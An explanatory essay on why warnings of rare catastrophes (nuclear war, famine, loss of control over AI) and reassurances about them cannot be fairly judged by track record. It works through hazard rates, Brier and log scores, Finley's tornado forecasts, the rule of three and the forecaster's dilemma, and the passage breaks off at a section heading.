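# Why predictions of catastrophe and predictions of safety cannot be scored alike

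## What warnings and reassurances claim, and how forecasts are scored

Disputes about rare disasters tend to divide people into two camps. A *warner* gives a disaster, such as a nuclear war, a global famine or the loss of human control over artificial intelligence, a substantially higher probability than others do. A *reassurer* gives the same disaster a very low probability or says it will not happen. Most years are *quiet years*, in which the disaster does not occur, so the reassurer usually seems to have been right and the warner wrong, however well or badly each judged the danger. Public argument mostly goes by who looks right. Which of them the evidence favors is a separate question, and meteorologists, statisticians and psychologists have been building tools to answer it since about 1950.

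The public argument is roughly that people have predicted doom for generations and it never came, so the latest prediction deserves no more belief than the earlier ones. The nature blog DFW Urban Wildlife lists 33 environmental predictions from 1958 to 2022 and concludes that "The Doomsayers have always been wrong, and the Naysayers have always been right." It takes the fact that "we are still here" as refuting every expired doomsday prediction, whatever its basis. Richard Rahn, a columnist in The Washington Times (2019), writes that the "end-of-the-world" crowd "has a terrible track record". *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) argues that the public should discount warnings about AI because earlier prophets of nuclear war, famine and oil exhaustion were wrong. The fullest recent version is Palladium's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which covers fears of air war after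 1918, nuclear weapons, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and AI.

This argument has some merit. If a hundred confident warnings from similar sources have failed, a listener has reason to trust the next one less. Palladium's essay is more careful than the slogan, since it grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge apart from the trend. But the argument works only if the items on its lists are failures, and many of them are not.

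### What a warning claims

"The dam will burst by June" and "the dam has a 5 percent chance of bursting each year" are both warnings. If the dam is still standing on the first of July, the first speaker was wrong, but the second speaker expected that outcome. Her 5 percent is a *hazard rate*, the probability that the disaster happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard of 5 percent, the chance of ten years in a row without a burst is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. The chance that the dam has burst exceeds 50 percent only after fourteen years. One year without a burst may be slight evidence against her estimate, but it does not refute it.

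Bailey's first example is a forecast of this second sort. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell told *Playboy* that humanity might well be extinct before the end of the century, and put the odds at "about three to one against survival". That is a 75 percent chance of extinction over some 37 years. Spread evenly, it is a little under 4 percent a year, so on Russell's own figures any single year would very probably pass without extinction, and the whole period had one chance in four of doing so. Russell may have set the odds far too high, but humanity's survival counts against his estimate only to some degree and does not prove it wrong. Bailey nevertheless lists the remark under "failed prophecies" with claims of a different type. The biologist Paul Ehrlich said in 1968 that hundreds of millions would die of famine in the 1970s. S. Dillon Ripley, then secretary of the Smithsonian Institution,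 forecast that three quarters of all living animal species would be gone before 2000. As Bailey reports them, those two forecasts gave dates but no probabilities, and both were wrong when the dates passed.

Treating Russell like Ehrlich is a version of what Gardner, in *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse*, calls the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy". Gardner, a journalist who co-wrote *Superforecasting* with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, was answering people who said the experts had failed in the 2016 American election because they had given Donald Trump a 10 or 20 percent chance. An event with a 20 percent chance happens one time in five, so a single outcome cannot prove the estimate wrong. Gardner's other example is Russian roulette, where the player has about a 17 percent chance of dying, and surviving one turn does not refute a bystander who called the game dangerous.

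Warners cause part of the confusion themselves, because many of them give no probability. *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an exercise in which workshop participants wrote down the probability they understood by a "fair chance". Their answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. A warning in such terms can never be clearly wrong, which protects the warners from blame but also denies them credit. The media also affect which warnings people see. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, reviewed a set of forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those which mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists did. People who read warnings mainly on the internet will therefore see a disproportionate number that don't mention uncertainty.

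The DFW Urban Wildlife list also mixes predictions whose dates have passed with others that are still open. The predictions of an ice-free North Pole in 2008 and of whole nations lost to the sea by 2000 have plainly expired. But by the blogger's own summary, a 1979 story had the polar cap melting within the lifetime of children born around that year, and those children are now in their forties. Other entries are deadlines for action, such as a warning that disaster would follow unless people dealt with climate change by 2016. When such a deadline passes without action, the warner is committed to a disaster at some later and usually unstated time. That claim may be too vague to be useful, but it has not yet been proved false. Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy avoided this problem in an analysis for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank. According to The Washington Times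 (2019), they claimed only that no apocalyptic prediction "with due dates" that had already passed had come true.

Reassurances have the same two forms. "It will not happen" is a prophecy that gives the disaster a probability of zero. "It is very unlikely" allows that the disaster could happen. In the present debate over human extinction, the better-informed people on both sides speak in probabilities. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger reports the results of a project that asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Domain experts said 6 percent on average. Superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments, said 1 percent. Spread over eighty years, those figures are annual risks of roughly one in 1,300 and one in 8,000. The two groups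 differ by a factor of six, but both are more than 99.9 percent confident that humans will not go extinct next year.

### The four cases

A forecaster can warn or reassure, and the disaster can happen or not. Weather forecasters call the four combinations hits, false alarms, misses and correct non-events, as EUMeTrain's training page *What is a contingency table?* explains.

| What happened | Forecasters' term | What an observer usually concludes | What may also be true |
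|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, then disaster | Hit | The warner had foresight | The warner repeats the warning every year and would have had a hit sooner or later |
| Warning, then a quiet year | False alarm | The warner cried wolf | The danger was real and this year went well, or people acted on the warning |
| Reassurance, then disaster | Miss | The reassurer was blind or negligent | The chance really was small, and it came up anyway |
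| Reassurance, then a quiet year | Correct non-event | The reassurer has sound judgment | Almost anybody would have been right |

The scheme suits yes-or-no forecasts, so a probability has to be converted to a "yes" or a "no". Someone who says "5 percent this year" thinks a quiet year is nineteen times as likely as a disaster, so strictly, she has forecast "no", and a quiet year makes her right. But listeners hear an alarm, count her forecast as a "yes", and record a false alarm. Russell, at 75 percent, at least thought disaster more likely than not, but she loses credit even though she thought it unlikely.

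Some warnings look like false alarms because they worked. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn't the First Earth Day's Predictions Come True?* says that some environmental forecasts from 1970 failed because of faulty logic and others because they changed what people did. Even skeptics supply evidence for this. Rahn writes that mankind "has solved every problem that was supposed to end its existence", so the problems were presumably real. Palladium's essay recounts how most wealthy countries mandated scrubbers, lined landfills and waste treatment during the 1970s, after which the predicted poisoning of the environment did not happen. Warners can abuse this defense because it is available for any disaster that fails to happen, so it needs evidence that people acted and that their actions mattered.

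Correct forecasts that nothing will happen deserve equal suspicion. A forecast verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research center, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always accurate but rarely useful. According to the guide, forecasters may be justified in deliberately predicting a rare event more often than it occurs when missing it would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport.

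A count of false alarms does not measure skill by itself. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, consider hypothetical forecasters who are about as good as real superforecasters at telling threats from non-threats. To catch half of the events that occur, these forecasters must accept false alarms on 16 percent of the occasions when nothing happens. To catch 84 percent, they must accept false alarms on half of those occasions, and to catch 99 percent, on nine in ten. Their skill is the same in all three cases, and only their tolerance for false alarms differs. Tetlock and colleagues regard that tolerance as a value judgment for policymakers, separate from the forecaster's job of getting the probabilities right.

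### Scoring a probability

Statisticians judge probability forecasts with a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe the usual procedure of averaging each forecaster's penalties over many events and preferring the forecaster with the lower average.

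The two most common rules are easy to state. The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

A forecaster who says 5 percent pays 0.0025 in a quiet year and 0.9025 if the disaster comes. The *log score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

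$$\text{log score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to the actual outcome})$$

The same forecaster then pays about 0.05 in a quiet year and 3.0 after a disaster.

Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means that a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she reports what she believes. Suppose she believes the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent. Reporting 5 percent gives her an expected Brier penalty of 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025, or 0.0475. Reporting either zero or 10 percent raises it to 0.05, so understating the danger by five points and exaggerating it by five points are penalized equally in expectation.

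A rule that penalizes the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, lacks this property. A forecaster who privately puts the chance of disaster at one in twenty has an expected penalty of 0.095 if she reports that figure and 0.05 if she forecasts zero, so she does best by telling the public that the disaster will not happen. Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong has the same defect, because for any event less likely than not, "no" is the answer most likely to be right.

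The log score penalizes forecasters who are certain and wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does. A flat "it will never happen" gets an infinite penalty if the disaster comes, and a flat "it will happen by the end of June" gets one if June ends without it. Tetlock and colleagues call logarithmic scoring "extremely punitive" toward forecasters who miss events of tiny probability. The choice of rule matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Among forecasting sites, Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

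The *base rate* is how often an event of a given kind happens. UCAR (2018), in training slides for forecasters, computes it as the number of cases in which the event occurred divided by all cases, so a river that floods in 4 years out of 100 has a base rate of 4 percent. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 5 of every 100 events given a 5 percent probability happen. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A year without the event has probability 0.99 if the true annual hazard is 1 percent and 0.95 if it is 5 percent, so such a year favors the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts.

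### Three kinds of disaster

How useful these tools are depends on the disaster. Hurricanes, recessions and floods recur, so they have base rates, and questions about them *resolve*, meaning they get a definite answer against which forecasts can be scored. Over enough seasons, average scores separate good forecasters from bad. Even for such events, scoring can be slow. The tournaments that identified superforecasters used questions that would resolve soon, which gave quick feedback. The question writers also chose outcomes they judged to have between a 10 and a 90 percent chance, because questions that are too easy or too hard reveal little about who forecasts well. Critics doubt that such methods can work for much rarer events because, as Tetlock and colleagues summarize their position, "we may have to wait centuries" to learn which forecasters are well calibrated.

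Other disasters would be the first of their kind but would leave survivors who could check the forecasts. For example, no two states have yet fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons. Such a war would give each forecaster only one score. Until one happens, there is no base rate, so forecasters have to argue from near-misses, comparable events or the mechanism that would cause it, and they can reasonably disagree about which comparison is apt.

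A *terminal catastrophe*, such as human extinction, leaves nobody to score the forecasts. Rode and Fischbeck write that apocalyptic forecasts have "no prior history" and "are observed only in their failure". The scored record can therefore include false alarms and correct reassurances, but never a correct warning or a mistaken reassurance. Deciding whether survival is evidence at all is then harder than the ordinary likelihood ratio suggests.

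The wording of a forecast often determines which kind of disaster is being predicted. Russell considered nuclear war terminal, whereas Palladium's essay treats it as a war that could kill a hundred million people and still leave others to rebuild. Stanley Baldwin, the former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that European civilization would be "wiped out" when the next war came, chiefly from the air. The war came and cities were bombed, but European civilization survived, although about 7 percent of Europe's population died by Palladium's estimate. Baldwin's warning therefore contains both a hit and a false alarm, and a critic who lists it as one failure misses the hit. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander makes a related objection on his blog Astral Codex Ten. People who warned of overpopulation or global cooling predicted that many people would die, not everybody, and some predictions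 of mass death have come true. The fact that "we are still here" doesn't show whether a forecast of famine was right, because that depends on how many people starved.

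## Why the forecaster who says "no disaster" usually leads

In the spring of 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, who had studied tornadoes since 1878, tried to forecast them. Usually twice a day, he stated whether conditions over the next several hours favored a tornado in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) gives the pooled results for March, April and May.

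| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anybody could do better by forecasting "no tornado" every time. That forecast would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent, with 51 errors compared with Finley's 95.

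Yet Finley plainly knew something about tornadoes. If he had issued his 100 warnings at random, about two would have coincided with a tornado, but 28 did. Gilbert found a "serious fallacy" in treating forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult when tornadoes were so rare. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure that November. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted (28 of 51, or 55 percent) and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which Finley had predicted one (72 of 2,752, or 3 percent). Finley scores 0.52, and a forecaster who always says "no" scores zero.

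Accuracy, the share of forecasts that are correct, becomes a worse measure of skill as the event gets rarer. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) shows that as the probability of an event approaches zero, accuracy approaches the share of non-events that the forecaster calls correctly, so skill at detecting the event has almost no effect on the score.

Peirce could show that Finley's forecasts had skill because the record contained 51 tornadoes. With none, the share of tornadoes caught would have been undefined (zero divided by zero), and every warning would have been a false alarm. Records of the disasters that warners and reassurers disagree about often contain one event or none. A proper scoring rule fixes the problem Gilbert found, since a constant "no" no longer has the best expected score, but the record still has too few events to test the warnings.

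### Thirty years with a 2 percent hazard

Suppose a disaster has a true hazard rate of 2 percent every year. (Hazards that rise with time need separate treatment.) The warner correctly forecasts 2 percent, while the reassurer forecasts 0.1 percent, which is too low by a factor of 20. Under the log score, they receive the following penalties.

| | Warner (2%) | Reassurer (0.1%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
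| Quiet year | 0.0202 | 0.0010 | Reassurer gains 0.0192 |
| Disaster year | 3.912 | 6.908 | Warner gains 2.996 |

One disaster affects the forecasters' relative scores more than 156 quiet years combined. So in any record of up to 157 years, the forecaster who warned of disaster leads if one has occurred, and otherwise the one who said "no disaster" leads.

If the chance of disaster is 2 percent a year, the probability of 30 years without one is 0.98 to the thirtieth power, or about 55 percent. So after 30 years of scoring under a proper rule, a forecaster who understated the danger twentyfold is more likely than not to be ahead of one who had it exactly right. This remains true through year 34. After 50 years, the forecaster who understated the danger still has a 36 percent chance of leading, and after a century 13 percent.

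The reassurer's lead is weak evidence, though. After 30 quiet years it is 30 × 0.0192, or 0.576. A difference in log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the ratio is *e* to the power 0.576, or about 1.8 to 1 in the reassurer's favor. A listener who at first found the two equally credible should now give the reassurer a 64 percent chance of being right and lower her estimate of next year's risk from 1.05 percent to 0.78 percent. A listener who began at 9 to 1 in favor of the warner should still favor the warner by about 5 to 1.

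It takes about 156 quiet years for the evidence to favor the reassurer by 20 to 1. If the warner is right, a quiet spell that long has only a 4 percent chance of happening. A single disaster shifts the odds much faster, multiplying them by 20 in the warner's favor. If it comes in year 30, the 29 quiet years before it have shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.7 toward the reassurer, so the whole record favors the warner by about 11 to 1.

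No other analysis could get more information out of the thirty years. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) draws on a theorem that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. When two hypotheses are fully specified, no test is more likely to detect the right one than a likelihood-ratio test with the same rate of false rejections. The difference in log scores is the logarithm of that likelihood ratio. The paper also reports simulated comparisons using scores that put extra weight on extreme outcomes. When only the most extreme outcomes carried weight, tests based on these scores identified the better forecast much less often than tests based on the ordinary log score. The ratio of 1.8 to 1 is small because thirty quiet years provide little information about a 2 percent hazard.

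The Brier score gives the same leader by smaller margins. In a quiet year the warner's penalty is 0.0004 and the reassurer's is 0.000001. In a disaster year the penalties are 0.960 for the warner and 0.998 for the reassurer, so the warner's advantage in one disaster year outweighs the reassurer's in about 94 quiet years. After 30 years the reassurer again leads exactly when no disaster has occurred, which still has a probability of 55 percent.

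The two rules rank the forecasters differently when the warner's forecast is somewhat too high. Suppose she says 5 percent when the true hazard is 2 percent. On the log score she still expects to beat the man who says 0.1 percent, because her expected penalty is 0.012 a year above that of a forecaster who gives the true probability, and his is 0.041 above it. On the Brier score she expects to lose to him, because that rule depends on absolute distance from the true probability, and she is 3 points away while he is 1.9. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) derives the general result that when the true probability is below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than any forecast of more than twice the true probability.

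*The problem with the Brier score* treats this as a plain error. In its example, an event has a true probability of one in ten, and a forecast of zero scores better than a forecast of one in four, even though only the second allowed for the event. The paper concludes that nobody should use the Brier score to choose between forecasts. That goes too far, because the rule is proper and still ranks the true probability first, but users do need to know that it is lenient toward forecasts near zero. Serafini and colleagues advise choosing the rule to suit the task, and suggest that the log score may be better where overconfidence could lead to deaths.

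Mixing rare events with ordinary questions hides skill on the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about events with a 5 percent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the rest averages about 0.125 on the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events who does moderately well on the even-odds questions averages about 0.1 and ranks higher.

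### Why a proper rule does not prevent this

Properness concerns the average over many trials. Over a thousand years at a 2 percent hazard, the warner can expect about 20 disasters and 980 quiet years. She gains about 60 points from the disasters and loses about 19 in the quiet years, so she finishes about 41 points ahead, or 0.041 a year. No thirty-year record matches that average, because she ends up 0.58 points behind if there is no disaster and at least 2.4 ahead if there is at least one. The standard deviation of a single year's difference in score is 0.42, ten times its mean.

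Serafini and colleagues make the same distinction for earthquakes. A proper scoring rule ranks forecasts correctly on average, they write, but the score from any finite set of observations could be far from that average. So they compute a confidence interval for the expected difference in scores and prefer one model only when the interval excludes zero. Otherwise they state no preference, an option rarely allowed in public arguments about catastrophe.

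The warner would also score worse in quiet years under any other strictly proper rule. If a higher forecast scored as well as a lower one when nothing happened, forecasters could raise their stated probabilities without scoring worse in quiet years and would score better if the disaster came, so honest reporting would no longer be the best policy. The reassurer in the example therefore has at least a 55 percent chance of leading after thirty years under every such rule. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) offers a rule designed for rare events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who gives the event probability *q* scores 1 − *q* whatever happens, plus the logarithm of *q* (a negative number) if the event occurs. If the warner forecasts 2 percent and the reassurer 0.1 percent, the reassurer scores 0.019 more in each quiet year and about 3.0 less in a disaster year, almost exactly as under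 the log score.

The usual significance tests can make matters worse. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) studies forecasters who give a range that should contain, for example, tomorrow's electricity price with 99 percent probability. The forecaster with the narrower range is like the one who says "no disaster". When the price lands inside both ranges, the forecasters' scores differ only by the difference in width, which is known the day before. Only the days when the price falls outside a range provide new information, so Coelho concludes that the number of these misses is the effective sample size. Ten thousand days of such forecasts contain little more than a hundred informative cases.

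Coelho then examines the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to judge whether one forecaster's average score is better than another's by more than luck. The test divides the average lead by an estimate of the lead's variability. In a record with no misses, the lead hardly varies, so the ratio is large. Coelho proves that in long records, the probability that the test declares the less cautious forecaster significantly better is at least the probability of seeing no misses, whichever forecaster is better.

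Over thirty quiet years, the reassurer leads the warner by 0.0192 every year. Because the lead never changes, its estimated variability is zero, and the test gives complete certainty that the reassurer is better, even though the evidence favors the reassurer by only 1.8 to 1.

Coelho's paper is a recent preprint by a single researcher, and its financial evidence covers only seven stock indices. He ran the test on them in windows of 250 days. When the test significantly favored the less cautious model, the ranking on the remaining days contradicted it in 18.4 percent of cases, compared with 6.9 percent when it favored the more cautious model.

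Luck is more likely to decide who leads when there are many forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulates contests in which many forecasters of varying accuracy give probabilities for about 100 events. Between two forecasters, the more accurate one will probably score better. But the winner of the whole contest is less likely than intuition suggests to be one of the few best, because with so many entrants some middling ones will be lucky. Thirty years of watching for one kind of disaster provide much less evidence than 100 events do, so luck affects the ranking far more.

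### Exaggerated warnings are slow to show too

If the true hazard is instead 0.1 percent, the reassurer is exactly right, and the warner, who still says 2 percent, overstates it twentyfold. The forecasts and penalties are unchanged, so each possible record still supports the same conclusion. Only the probability of each record changes.

| Disasters in 30 years | Chance if the true hazard is 2% | Chance if the true hazard is 0.1% | Who leads, and the likelihood ratio |
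|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 97% | Reassurer, 1.8 to 1 |
| One | 33% | 3% | Warner, 11 to 1 |
| Two or more | 12% | 0.04% | Warner, over 200 to 1 |

After thirty years, a forecaster who exaggerates the risk will almost certainly trail the one who says "no disaster", but the margin is very weak evidence against her. A 2 percent annual hazard would produce the same quiet record more than half the time, and it takes about 156 quiet years for the odds against her to reach 20 to 1. In about one case in thirty, a very unlikely disaster will happen during the three decades and make her look right, even though she exaggerated the risk.

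A short proof shows that no opponent could expose her much sooner. If she claims a hazard of *h* a year, she gives *n* quiet years in a row a probability of (1 − *h*) to the power *n*. Nobody can give them a probability above 1. The likelihood ratio against her therefore cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{(1-h)^n}$$

however small the true hazard is. For this to reach 20, *n* must be at least

$$\frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-h)} \approx \frac{3}{h}$$

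The minimum is 148 years for a yearly chance of 2 percent, about 58 years for the engineer in the last section who gave a dam a 5 percent chance of bursting each year, and about 3,000 years for someone who claims 0.1 percent.

How long an exaggerated forecast of disaster escapes refutation depends almost entirely on the probability it claims, and smaller claims last longer. Someone who says 2 percent when the true risk is one in a million can go unrefuted for nearly as long as someone who says 2 percent when the true risk is 0.1 percent. This is why the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that overestimates of AI risk can go undetected.

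A warner who exaggerates the danger falls a little further behind in each quiet year, while a reassurer who understates it moves further ahead until a disaster erases the whole lead at once. With these numbers, evidence accumulates at an average of 0.041 a year against the understating reassurer and 0.016 a year against the exaggerating warner, so a twentyfold exaggeration takes more than twice as long to detect, on average, as a twentyfold understatement. It doesn't seem that way to the public, because the warner is visibly behind from the first year.

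### The rule of three

The same arithmetic, turned around, gives a limit on what a clean record can prove. Suppose that an event has not happened in *n* independent trials. Its probability *p* could be zero, or it could be higher and the record lucky. Statisticians commonly draw the line at the value of *p* for which a record this clean would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

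The *rule of three* gives an upper 95 percent confidence bound on the probability of an event that has never happened. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

After 30 years without a disaster, the upper bound on the annual risk is 10 percent, well above both the warner's estimate of 2 percent and the reassurer's 0.1 percent. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and 77 years without a war in which both sides used them put the upper bound at about 4 percent a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent from the record alone would take about 3,000 years without a disaster.

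This also applies to surgery. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) looked at published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the risk was still between 4 in 1,000 and 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on a single such series.

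People who warn of disaster can misuse the rule by treating its bound as an estimate, which is as easy a mistake as ignoring the rule when predicting safety. A bound of 10 percent does not mean that the hazard is probably near 10 percent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, reports, for example, that regulatory guidance prescribes the rule for assigning frequencies to some side effects found only after a drug went on sale. This can make a side effect appear more common than it is.

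Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the estimated risk of an event that has not yet been observed depends on prior beliefs. Their example is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 patients out of 10,000. A new one has been used on 167 patients without a reaction. The observed frequency is zero, while the rule of three gives 1.8 percent, twelve times the risk of the old agent. Neither figure is a sensible best guess.

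Winkler and colleagues first judged that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one and 95 percent likely to have a risk below 0.75 percent. After none of the 167 patients had an event, the expected risk was 0.022 percent and the upper bound 0.11 percent. They also tried several starting assumptions that statisticians use to express ignorance, which gave upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8 percent. These assumptions are meant to have little effect on the result, but with no events in the data, the upper bound depended mostly on which one was used.

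The higher estimate of a risk is not always the safer one. Winkler and two colleagues examined the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 negatives, and nobody knew the test's false-positive rate. When they used the rule-of-three bound for that rate, they calculated a 1.8 percent chance that Casey had the disorder. When they used their best estimate of the rate, the chance was 5.3 percent. Overstating the risk of a false alarm had made her illness look less likely. They recommend being "candid" about the whole range of uncertainty rather than "conservative".

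### Fifty towns and one world

For disasters that recur in many places, forecasters can get more evidence without waiting longer. Suppose that 50 towns each face the 2 percent hazard, independently of one another, and that the warner and the reassurer give every town the same forecasts as before. Over thirty years, there would be 1,500 town-years of data and about 30 disasters. The reassurer would lead only if nine or fewer disasters occurred, and the probability of that is about six in a million.

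Pooling is equally good at exposing a forecaster who exaggerates the hazard. If the true hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the 50 towns can expect one or two disasters in thirty years. The warner leads only if there are at least ten, which has a probability of about four in a million. Thirty years of pooled records are enough to settle a dispute that one town's records could not settle in a century.

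Finley pooled forecasts in this way, and his 18 districts and roughly 150 forecasting occasions gave him 51 tornado cases in three months. In the earthquake experiments that Serafini and colleagues discuss, scientists use a finer grid, dividing a region into cells a tenth of a degree across and scoring each model over all of them. In the days before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, the estimated probability of a strong earthquake in the area was roughly 0.1 percent. We can judge that estimate by checking a large number of similar forecasts for other places and times, but not from L'Aquila alone.

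The towns have to be comparable, however, and their disasters have to be separate events. H. A. Hazen complained in 1887 that the scoring of Finley's forecasts combined districts where tornadoes were common with districts where they were rare. Serafini and colleagues call it a "significant assumption" to treat all cells as having the same probability, and also work through the harder case where the probabilities differ. Independence matters at least as much, because if one river floods all 50 towns in the same week, the pool contains only one flood, and the reassurer's chance of leading after thirty years rises back toward 55 percent.

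A disaster that would be the first of its kind for the whole world has no such pool of past cases. Thirty years supply only 30 of the 1,500 world-years needed. Analysts can widen the pool with comparable events, but their estimate then depends largely on which events they choose. For nuclear war, they could pool all the wars that great powers have fought over the past few centuries, or only the years since 1949, during which rival states have had nuclear weapons. Great-power wars are frequent in the first pool, while the second contains no nuclear exchange. Forecasters can cite the first pool to warn of nuclear war or the second to reassure, and no scoring rule can determine which pool the next war will come from.

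## What happens when only disasters, or only quiet years, are scored

The comparisons so far included every year, with or without a disaster. But people tend to start judging forecasters after a disaster, when they ask who saw it coming. Lerch and colleagues collected headlines from 2007 to 2015 that show this. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated the few economists who had predicted it (one headline in The Guardian was "He told us so"). After storms it blamed the weather services, and after the L'Aquila earthquake it covered the trial of seismologists who had not warned the public.

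Judging forecasts only in the cases that turned out one way is called *selection on the outcome*. In the last section's example, the true hazard is 2 percent a year, the warner says 2 percent and the reassurer says 0.1 percent. Suppose a third forecaster says 50 percent every year. Over a thousand years with 20 disasters, the three forecasters' total penalties under the log score are as follows.

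| Years counted | Warner (2%) | Reassurer (0.1%) | Third forecaster (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 disaster years | 78 | 138 | 14 |
| The 980 quiet years | 20 | 1 | 679 |
| All 1,000 years | 98 | 139 | 693 |

A critic who scores only the disasters ranks the third forecaster first, although he exaggerated the danger 25-fold. One who scores only the quiet years ranks the reassurer first, although he understated it 20-fold. The warner, who had the probability exactly right, ranks first only when the critic scores every year.

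If people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity makes a forecaster look good, and forecasters have to choose between their honest forecast and the one that will earn them praise. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

### A forecast that is wrong on purpose

Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the dilemma in a simulation where they knew what the right forecast was. They drew 10,000 numbers, each the sum of a predictable part μ and random noise ε:

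$$Y = \mu + \varepsilon, \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \tfrac{1}{3}\right), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

Here N(*m*, *v*) is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and variance *v*, so the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the numbers are flood levels on a standardized scale, the disasters are the top 5 percent, those above 1.64.

The "perfect" forecaster sees μ and forecasts it, which is the best anyone can do because the noise is unpredictable. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run average, 0, and forecasts that every time. The "extremist" also sees μ but adds 2.5 to it.

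| Forecaster | Mean absolute error, all draws | Mean absolute error, top 5% | Mean squared error, all draws | Mean squared error, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all the draws, the extremist's average absolute error is almost four times that of the perfect forecaster, but on the top 5 percent of outcomes he beats every other forecaster.

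The extremist wins on the top 5 percent of draws because an extreme outcome usually takes luck as well as a strong signal. These draws, all above 1.64, average about 2.06, and on average only a third of that comes from μ. The perfect forecaster therefore predicts about 0.7, which is about 1.4 too low, while the extremist predicts about 3.2, which is only 1.1 too high. The extremist also wins on these draws when the forecasters state whole probability distributions. Under the log score, the perfect forecaster does much better over all draws, averaging 1.22 to the extremist's 5.90, but does worse on the top 5 percent, averaging 2.30 to 1.88.

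The extremist's advantage depends on the outcome being hard to predict. If μ explained most of the variation, the perfect forecaster would also predict extreme outcomes closely, and adding 2.5 would make those forecasts worse. On squared error, the extremist stops beating the perfect forecaster on the top 5 percent of outcomes once μ explains more than about 39 percent of the variance. Lerch and colleagues suggest that predictability may be weak enough for the dilemma to matter in macroeconomics and seismology. The same is probably true of wars and financial crashes.

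Lerch and colleagues also found the reversal in real data. They compared four statistical models of American GDP growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011, at two horizons and under two proper scores, giving eight comparisons between any two models. A model that let its parameters and volatility change over time beat a simple one with constant volatility in all eight. When they scored only the most extreme tenth or so of the quarters, those with very low growth or very high inflation, the simple model won all eight. The restricted scores also made every model look worse at forecasting inflation in the current quarter than a year ahead, which is hard to believe of any forecasting method and strongly suggests that something is wrong with the scoring.

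### How much it pays to misreport

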